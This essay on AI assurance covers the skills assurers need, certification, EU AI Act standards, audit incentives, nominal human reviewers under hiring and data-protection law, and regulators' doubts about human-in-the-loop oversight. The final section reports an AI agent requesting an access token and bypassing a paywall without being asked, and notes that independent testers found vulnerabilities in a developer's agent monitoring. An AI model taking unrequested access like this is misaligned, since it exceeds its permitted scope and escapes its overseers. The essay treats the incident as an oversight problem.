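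One objection to letting elected politicians decide is that they may not protect the people most at risk. Welfare applicants are a minority, and promising to cut fraud can win votes. The DWP cites a manifesto commitment to reduce waste among its reasons for using the advances model. Under elected governments, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Human rights exist partly to limit what a majority can do to a minority. Politicians also need experts to tell them what a system does. Groot Wassink could cite evidence of bias only because his staff had looked for it.

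This is a good argument for legal limits and independent evidence, but a weaker one for letting experts choose the policy. For a public body, it is probably most defensible for elected representatives to decide in public, before anyone builds the system, whether its purpose is acceptable and what results would end the project. Testers and ethics reviewers would report directly to the representatives, and courts would enforce people's rights against the representatives if necessary. A private company has no elected council, so the reviewers' right to publish and the law on what the company may sell matter more there.

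The people a system will assess should have a stronger role than Amsterdam gave them. They know what an investigation is like, and they can question whether the organisation has chosen the right problem. Members of the Participation Council wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people missing out on benefits they were entitled to, which an engineer told to detect incorrect applications is unlikely to propose.

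De Koning believed that the whole council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were very afraid of another scandal. If so, giving the council a veto would have meant rejecting Smart Check in advance. The council's 15 members also could not speak for everyone affected, including people whom caseworkers wrongly single out. But the council was not defending the old system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told journalists that it had always complained about discrimination by caseworkers.

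A reasonable compromise would let such a body require a public debate and vote by elected representatives before development begins, and a written answer to each of its objections. Amsterdam can no longer try this with the Participation Council, which it discontinued in 2024.

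## Who is qualified to assure an AI system?

Councillors, judges and benefit recipients usually cannot inspect a model or recalculate its error rates, so they depend on assurers who can. Yet the field has no agreed list of skills and no professional body to uphold standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK is the trade association for British technology companies, and some of its members provide AI assurance.

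### The skills one assessment needs

Even the invented benefits tool from earlier sections raises questions in at least six fields.

| Field | A question about the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Does the tool rely on a data field that is often missing or out of date? |
| Statistics | Is the gap between groups A and B larger than chance would produce? |
| Law | Can the department justify that gap under discrimination law? |
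| Ethics | Should the department screen everyone who asks for help? |
| Human factors, the study of how people work with machines | Can caseworkers catch wrong flags at their normal pace? |
| Benefits administration | Which "errors" are only changes in an applicant's circumstances? |

These fields each take years to learn, and universities usually teach them in separate departments. The answers also depend on one another. The statistician needs the lawyer to say which groups the law protects, and someone from the benefits office to explain how investigators chose the past cases in the data.

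The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studied what AI auditors need to know. They concluded that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and their clients' sectors. People who audit an organisation's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Auditors also have to evaluate a system's wider effects on society.

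Courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit cover parts of AI auditing, but there is no clear route into the field. Firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. Clients therefore have no easy way to compare one firm's auditors with another's.

### One generalist or a mixed team?

A broadly trained assurer costs less than a team, has to answer for the whole conclusion, and may notice that a statistical choice has legal consequences. But a generalist's knowledge may be too shallow. A generalist might accept a vendor's claim that staff review every uncertain output, without knowing that a small change in setup can make nearly every output look certain, as happened in Yorke's experiment. Generalists may also fail to recognise when they need help.

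A mixed team has more depth, but its members can each answer the question they were given and still miss a problem. Suppose the statistician reports that the benefits tool's flags are equally likely to be right for both groups. The lawyer may take this to mean that the tool is fair, and never ask whether it flags blameless people in group A twice as often. Teams also cost more and take longer, and someone has to settle their disagreements.

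The Turing Institute research seems to favour a combination, since it describes both knowledge that every auditor needs and specialist skills. For a system that can stop someone's income, the safest choice is probably a team whose leader knows enough about each field to question the specialists. One good generalist may be enough for a tool that sorts office mail. These are judgements, because there seems to be no experiment comparing what a generalist and a team miss when they assess the same system.

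### A growing market that is short of people

The UK government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy and employed an estimated 12,500 people. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year. If employment grew at the same rate, the sector would need more than 230,000 people, although better tools would presumably reduce that number.

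These figures are rough. The government's roadmap also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, less than a third of the other total, so the size of the market depends heavily on which companies are counted. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats the £18.8 billion forecast, which implies nearly nineteenfold growth, but also quotes a techUK director who expects sixfold growth in a decade.

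The evidence of a shortage comes mostly from employers. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. The quality of existing certificates in AI assurance is hard to judge, and when the roadmap was published, none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS).

*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, in which 35 per cent of members called AI the biggest skills gap and four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The survey covered AI skills in general rather than assurance, and BCS itself offers certificates.

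Clients also need some expertise, because an assurer's report is of little use to them if they cannot tell whether it covers the right risks. Buckley (2026) notes in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that most operators of services such as energy and water buy their AI rather than build it. She wants the government to recognise procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance.

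### Certifying people, processes or firms

The government's September 2025 roadmap compared three ways to improve the quality of assurance.

| Route | What the certifier checks | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | One person's skills and knowledge | Clients and employers can identify qualified people | Suitable training is scarce, and the profession has no clear boundaries |
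| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' work becomes more consistent | Most services are bespoke, and best practice keeps changing |
| Accreditation | A whole firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Clients get an independent judgement of the firm | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

The government chose to start with people, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying a process now could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Accreditation has a similar problem, since an accreditor needs a standard to judge a firm against. Process certification could also shut out small firms. In cybersecurity, certification under the international Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against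 it because of the cost.

A skills list and a code of conduct can be in place before experts agree on every test. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity specialists, offered a model to copy, and BCS had already called for a register of AI assurers. Even so, the government thought it would be premature to set up a regulated profession.

Certifying individuals first is reasonable, but it suits generalists better than teams. A certificate would show that one auditor is competent, but not that the team sent to a hospital includes a statistician or anyone who understands radiology. It would also do little to stop a firm's managers from softening a qualified auditor's findings to keep a client. Accountancy regulates both individual auditors and their firms, and AI assurance will probably need to do the same. The government expects the other two routes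 to become more useful later.

### The Consortium's first year

In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which BCS leads, for an initial period of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of skills and competencies for assurers
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
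- a statement of the information that assurers need from clients
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- a vision for the profession, with recommendations on how to build it

techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism with its own certification, because it is the most mature part of the market. The code's influence will depend on clients. If an assurer breaks a voluntary code and loses their registration, they can carry on selling audits to anyone who doesn't check the register.

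Besides BCS, the founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The group is strong in standards, measurement and quality management. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only founding organisation that specialises in how AI affects society. No legal, psychological or equality body is a founding member, although the Consortium has observers and an industry advisory group led by techUK.

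Some members also have a commercial interest in how the Consortium defines the profession. BSI, for example, will help write the skills framework and already sells an algorithm auditing service. People who know the field and have no such interest would be hard to find, but these interests are a reason to publish drafts and invite outside criticism.

The Consortium does not appear to have published the code or the framework by early December 2026. Buckley wrote on 30 November that work on the roadmap was "well underway" but named no finished product from the Consortium, which has until June 2027.

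The work became more complicated in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT, the department that had set up the Consortium. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention assurance. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes AI policy as the most fragmented part of the reorganisation. One consultant told Ball they expected to get no work done with the government before September or October.

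The plan seems to have survived. Kanishka Narayan, who was a junior minister when he announced the Consortium, now attends cabinet, and BCS's deputy president said in September that BCS was still leading the group. It is less clear which department now has to make sure the group does its work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the government to go further by having the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and having UKAS certify the firms that meet them. This would add a check on whole firms in sectors where a failure could cut off power or water. However, the Institute specialises in security, so its requirements might do little to test whether a firm can judge fairness.

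### Formal rules on competence

Formal competence rules already exist for some assessors. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, applies to bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditors of management systems, which lets technical experts supplement the auditors' knowledge. But these auditors can be fully qualified without being able to test a product.

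Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems before sale. *Article 31*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a notified body to always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The body can outsource work but must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate it.

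This is in effect a rule for mixed teams. It does not name ethics, fundamental rights or human factors as fields of expertise, but it probably covers some of them indirectly, because the requirements for high-risk systems include managing risks to fundamental rights and designing for human oversight.

The Act requires expertise in fundamental rights more explicitly of public authorities than of the assessors they supervise. Article 28 requires the national authorities that designate notified bodies to have staff with the necessary expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. Article 70 requires the authorities that enforce the Act to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Neither article sets a qualification or a minimum number of staff.

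Notified bodies usually prove their competence through accreditation, but they do not all have to meet the same standard. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, traces which standard applies to which kind of assessment. For biometric systems, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the standard for organisations that certify products, because the assessor has to examine technical documents as well as management. For some machinery and radio equipment, they prefer the standard for management system auditors, with extra requirements on product knowledge. Assessors who have proved different skills could therefore check AI against the same articles of the Act.

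It is hard to say how many notified bodies are ready, because there seems to be no reliable count of those designated under the AI Act, although the European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish and update a list. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

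The total number of assessment bodies would also be a poor measure of capacity for any one kind of system. The 2026 amendment added *Annex XIV*, a list of codes that limits the types of AI each body may assess. For example, twenty bodies authorised only for medical devices could not assess a company's facial recognition system.

None of these rules apply to a provider that assesses its own hiring tool, and the Act has no comparable list of experts that the provider must employ for the assessment.

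### Who writes the European standards?

JTC 21, a committee set up in 2021 by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards that are supposed to make the Act's requirements precise. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

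In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on who sits on the committee. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire that found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint because the results are on an internal platform, the reply gives no response rate, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. A head count also cannot show who writes the text or attends enough meetings to influence it.

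Outsiders cannot easily check who employs each expert. The platform shows which national standards body appointed them but not their employer, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

The committee does include people who represent other interests. A small-business association leads the working group on risk management, and a consumer association has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, also takes part, as does Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that judged Rotterdam's welfare model.

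The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer association €1.37 million for all their work on standards, including those for AI. But the Commission's own evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the standard-setting process.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that the committee follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would exclude companies that build AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to ban industry experts, but it does not explain why the public should not know whom they work for. The ombudswoman's request for more transparency in November 2026 suggests that the Commission's reply did not fully satisfy her.

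### Should a technical committee settle questions about rights?

The EU AI Act uses broad phrases such as "sufficiently representative" data, which engineers cannot apply until someone turns them into a procedure. If a committee writes that procedure, it can draw on people who know what is technically possible, and the same procedure then applies across the EU.

The process also has safeguards. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission checks each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers.

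But these safeguards are weaker on questions of value. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law and the proper procedure. A choice about how large a gap between groups to tolerate can easily look like technical content. The Commission also says the public cannot claim a right to see drafts and minutes by arguing that they are law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. By then the committee has made its choices. People can comment earlier, but they may have to pay to read the full draft.

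Some questions about rights are also hard to settle in a technical standard. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Engineers can meet those criteria when they measure error rates, but nobody can write a reproducible test of whether a city should profile everyone who applies for welfare. A committee that has to write one may end up testing something easier to measure instead.

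The committee should probably decide how to measure, for instance how to calculate error rates for each group and how many cases a test needs. Legislators, regulators and courts should decide what harm people have to accept, because the public can challenge them. Where the law leaves that choice to the provider, a standard could require the provider to state the limit it chose and explain why.

If the finished standards prove inadequate, the Commission could also write its own specifications, and providers that followed them would get the same presumption of compliance as under the standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider in that case. Its officials would be easier to hold to account than anonymous experts, though they would need the same mix of skills. About a dozen of them reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025.

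Even a good standard may not ensure that a qualified person applies it. The same checklist says requirements should concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A standard could therefore specify a careful test for bias but let the provider choose who runs it.

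## What does the mix cost firms, and what does it demand of regulators?

A provider that chooses who tests its product usually pays for the testing too, and the deployer pays for the overseers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated both costs for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. The provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price in total. The deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

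These estimates depend on how much of the work a firm already does. A supporting study for the Commission put the cost at about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the product's price, for a firm that did none of it. A provider without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. The lower figure comes to less than €10,000 per product for a firm with twenty products, but a start-up with one product would pay more for the management system than for the product. The estimates predate the final Act, which added the rights impact assessment.

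The oversight figure of €8,000 a year looks low for a busy system. If an overseer costs €40 an hour, it buys 200 hours. The hypothetical benefits department needs 150 hours to review the flags from 10,000 applications, so the money would cover about 13,000 applications a year. For the supermarket with 50,000 job applications a month, 200 hours a year would allow just over a second for each.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes other problems that British banks and insurers raised in late 2025. They said that differences between UK, US and EU rules made compliance more expensive and stopped some firms from using the same AI across borders. They also said that internal risk teams were cautious, partly because they lacked AI expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to prove compliance. The summary gives no amounts, and firms have an interest in calling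 rules expensive, but these firms also supported the UK regulator's approach to AI, so their complaints were not just opposition to regulation.

### When the firm pays its assurer

An assurer who depends on a client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

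Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. A second team can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about whether a hiring tool is fair. Even so, a regulator could copy much of the design by choosing the assurer, collecting the fee from the firm, and having someone else redo a sample of the tests.

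Which firm pays for an audit also matters, because a provider having its own product audited hopes for a good result, while a hospital considering buying that product wants to know its faults. Several buyers can share the cost of an audit. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists these pooled audits among the ways a bank can check its AI suppliers. The board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and its practices are not binding.

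### Access and confidentiality

Independent assurers often see less than a firm's own staff, as Kim and colleagues note. The firm may have good reasons to withhold information. Its code and training data may be trade secrets, its test records may contain personal data, and a detailed account of a fraud detector's weaknesses would help fraudsters.

The Financial Stability Board suggests using certificates and model cards, which are short documents on a model's uses, data and limits, to inform customers without exposing secrets. It notes that these documents may not explain how to fit a model safely into a particular bank. A bank can negotiate audit and information rights in its contract to learn more. At the Bank of England's roundtables, firms said these negotiations were slow because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules banks must follow. Several wanted the Bank of England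 to help agree minimum standards for suppliers.

If a bank still can't get enough information, the Financial Stability Board recommends testing the system further, restricting it to low-risk uses, or having people oversee it more closely. The first two options seem sound, but the third is weaker because an overseer will struggle to spot errors in a system whose supplier won't explain its limits.

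An assurer does not always need to publish the code and data it examines. It could review them under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusion, methods, and a list of what the firm refused to show. Readers could then tell whether a clean result was based on little access.

### Who answers for a failure

After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, police officers took the blame rather than the people who had chosen the facial recognition system. Firms can likewise blame a reviewer who had half a minute for each case.

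British financial regulation makes this harder. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named manager is legally accountable for what happens in their area, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The responsibility therefore falls on someone who can usually hire more reviewers or switch the system off. Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, doubts that managers know how to meet this responsibility, because generative AI varies its output and works faster than any human oversight function. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also thinks the regime does not fully address tools that replace human decisions instead of assisting them.

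A senior manager can also be a scapegoat, if the supplier withheld the facts or the board refused the budget. A firm could reduce that risk by recording what each overseer and manager is allowed to change and who decides their staffing. If an overseer misses an error, the record would show whether they had a realistic chance of catching it.

### How a nominal reviewer can reduce a firm's duties

Some laws apply only if a machine plays a large enough part in a decision. This gives firms a reason to add a person, or to overstate the role of someone already involved.

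New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. But it covers a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules recognise three such cases:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The output carries more weight than any other criterion.
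- The output overrules a conclusion from other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's rating, both out of ten. The tool seems to fall outside the law because it counts for no more than the recruiter. Yet an applicant whom the recruiter rates 9 and the tool scores 2 averages 5.5, and loses to someone with two sixes. If the recruiter sees the tool's score first, automation bias may also pull the rating towards it, so that the tool in effect counts for more than half.

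The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a similar threshold in Article 22, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

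In a case brought by a woman who had been unable to get a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2023 for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the lender could not have explained how the score worked.

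The judgment makes a token human reviewer less useful, because courts must ask how much the result depends on the score. But it doesn't define how much dependence is too much. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score probably relies too heavily on the score, but one that rejects 60 per cent of them is harder to classify.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of the rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also loosened the restriction, so organisations can make most solely automated decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

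| Rule | Human role that takes a decision outside it | What the rule requires otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Someone whose judgement counts for at least as much as the tool's output, and whom the output does not overrule | A yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to applicants |
| EU, Article 22 | Someone whose decision does not depend heavily on the automated result | A permitted ground for the decision, and safeguards |
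| UK, 2025 Act | Someone with meaningful involvement in the decision | Notice, a chance to contest the decision, and human intervention on request |

The ICO makes the British test more concrete by expecting human reviewers to be independent and have a manageable caseload, among other things. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to approve arrangements that no experiment supports.

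All three rules make a human reviewer valuable to a firm before anyone knows whether the reviewer catches errors. A law can avoid this by prohibiting the harm itself. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of AI use. Adding a reviewer doesn't make discrimination lawful there, although somebody still has to detect it.

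### What New York's audits measure

A Local Law 144 audit calculates an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and advances 180 men and 90 women.

- Selection rate for men: 180 / 600 = 30 per cent
- Selection rate for women: 90 / 400 = 22.5 per cent
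- Impact ratio for women: 22.5 / 30 = 0.75

The audit must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination claim.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1, even if everyone in the top 5 per cent is a man. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent would then interview no women.

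The city's rules specify what to report and which data to use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, but may charge them for the audit. Some audit firms also sell other services. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe problems with the law's data requirements and impact ratios. They work for Eticas, an audit company that built software to help employers comply with the law, so they know the problems from experience and have a commercial interest in how cities solve them.

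### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law's definition. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it. An employer with a poor impact ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because a published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

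In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one.

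The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. According to a notice about the review on the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that AI is screening them. These applicants don't know to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss many of the employers it most needs to find.

The agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how automated hiring tools and similar systems affect employees. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but employers that give a tool's score the same weight as other criteria will stay outside the law until the definition changes.

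### What regulators can check

Local Law 144 shows the appeal and the weakness of a rule that is easy to check. An inspector needs only a browser to see whether an employer has posted an audit, but would need the employer's records, interviews with staff, and probably some test cases to find out whether a recruiter's judgement counted for half of the decision.

Broad principles that call for judgement fit more situations than detailed rules, and the banks and insurers at the Bank of England's roundtables mostly preferred them for AI. But firms can be unsure how to apply a principle. Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, report that many firms find it hard to say how a "human in the loop" (usually a person who approves each output before it takes effect) should work in practice, or to choose a fairness threshold and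 judge whether it is adequate.

A regulator can combine routine checks with expert investigation. It could require every employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool, how much weight the tool carries and what share of errors its reviewers caught in a test. An official can quickly see which employers have not answered. Experienced investigators can then spend their time on suspicious answers, such as a firm's claim that its recruiters overrule the tool whenever necessary when in fact they never do.

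This still takes skilled people, and regulators must recruit them from the same small pool as assurers. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected each EU country to need between one and 25 extra full-time staff to enforce the AI Act. One looks too few for a law that covers policing, schools, credit and hiring. New York's experience also suggests that having enough staff is not sufficient, since the city's reviewers looked for breaches and missed most of those the state's auditors found.

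### When a certificate replaces scrutiny

An understaffed regulator may be tempted to rely on certificates. The Financial Stability Board says that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 adds independent validation because it requires an outside audit. That is fair as long as the buyer understands that the auditor may never have tested the product.

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality management system. The body announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants before French authorities withdrew them in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. The EU later tightened its medical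 device law to require unannounced audits.

Fraud on that scale is unusual, and paper reviews are not good at finding it. An AI certificate is more likely to mislead because the product has changed since the assessment, or because the buyer uses it for a purpose the assessment didn't cover, than because of fraud. A regulator could inspect certified firms less often but still test a few certified systems at random. If those systems failed as often as uncertified ones, the certificate would be worth little.

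### Why financial regulators questioned the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board warned banks against relying on people to check individual outputs. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that the officials considered such checks inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI.

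Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point a month later about AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated ways of holding firms accountable might be necessary.

Part of the problem is volume. If a bank's agent makes 50,000 payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the bank needs more than 50 full-time checkers. If the agent needs approval only for the largest 1 per cent, one person can do the checks in about four hours. But that person will never see a long run of small wrong payments, so someone else has to watch the totals.

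The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes the human in the loop as one form of oversight among several. In other forms, people step in only when something looks wrong, set the limits of what a system may do, shut it down, or hear appeals from customers. The draft says that overseers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and that firms should check whether they are effective and investigate reviewers who approve everything. Even if machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and its staff remain accountable.

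Overall accountability identifies whom a bank should punish after a failure, which may encourage care, but it does not ensure that someone stops a payment before a customer loses their savings. Other officials still want people to supervise the work closely. The European Banking Authority has been checking with national authorities that bankers adequately oversee the processes they hand to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). A working group in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also still lists the human in the loop as a useful feature, alongside adversarial testing and documented decisions.

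The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published in October, calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. The regulators' doubts in May therefore led to more selective human oversight rather than less, with a named firm or manager responsible for the rest.

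### Should the EU have postponed its rules?

Supporters of postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules make the practical argument that the harmonised standards were not ready. The first one reached the Official Journal in October 2026, two months after the original deadline for hiring tools. Without the others, providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and some would have paid for the work twice. Large firms can afford a wrong guess more easily than small ones. Some of the authorities that would designate assessors were not ready either.

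One group of critics thinks the EU should have changed the law itself. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they only delayed the problem. Firms gained 16 months before the rules for hiring tools apply, but will then face almost the same duties.

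The opposite objection is that people will go without the AI Act's protections in the meantime. If a CV-screening tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, discrimination and data protection law will still apply, but the employer will have no duty under the Act to tell the applicant about the tool, keep its logs, or assign an overseer with the authority to correct it. Because the rules can exempt tools already on the market, the delay will last much longer than 16 months for some applicants. Finished standards will also not close gaps in the law itself, such as the exemption of most private employers from rights impact assessments.

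The case for delay is strongest for requirements that need technical detail, such as accuracy and robustness. It is weaker for the deployer's simpler duties, because an employer can tell applicants about a tool or let a recruiter overrule it without a European standard. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest. Deployers would have lacked the full instructions that providers must eventually supply, but applicants would at least have known that a machine was assessing them.

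## Can expert judgement keep up with frontier models and AI agents?

Financial regulators already doubt that bank staff can check everything an AI agent does. An agent takes many steps, often faster than anyone can read them. The most capable agents also run on frontier models, whose developers know far more about them than any outsider does. Both facts make oversight and assurance harder.

An overseer can approve every step an AI agent takes and still miss what the agent is doing overall. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals from the US state of Georgia without being asked. Programs routinely request access tokens, so a reviewer who saw only that request would have had little reason to stop it.

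A small error rate per step also becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps to finish a job, and one step in 1,000 does harm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33 per cent. Having a person check all 400 steps would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

Developers therefore use software to monitor their agents, and experts can test that software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Testing a monitor seems a better use of scarce experts than reading transcripts, since each fix improves the monitoring of every later job.

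Test results are also harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that when a model uses tools over many steps, its performance depends on the task's environment and the software around the model. A good result in one setup may be weak evidence of how the same model will perform with access to a firm's email and payments.

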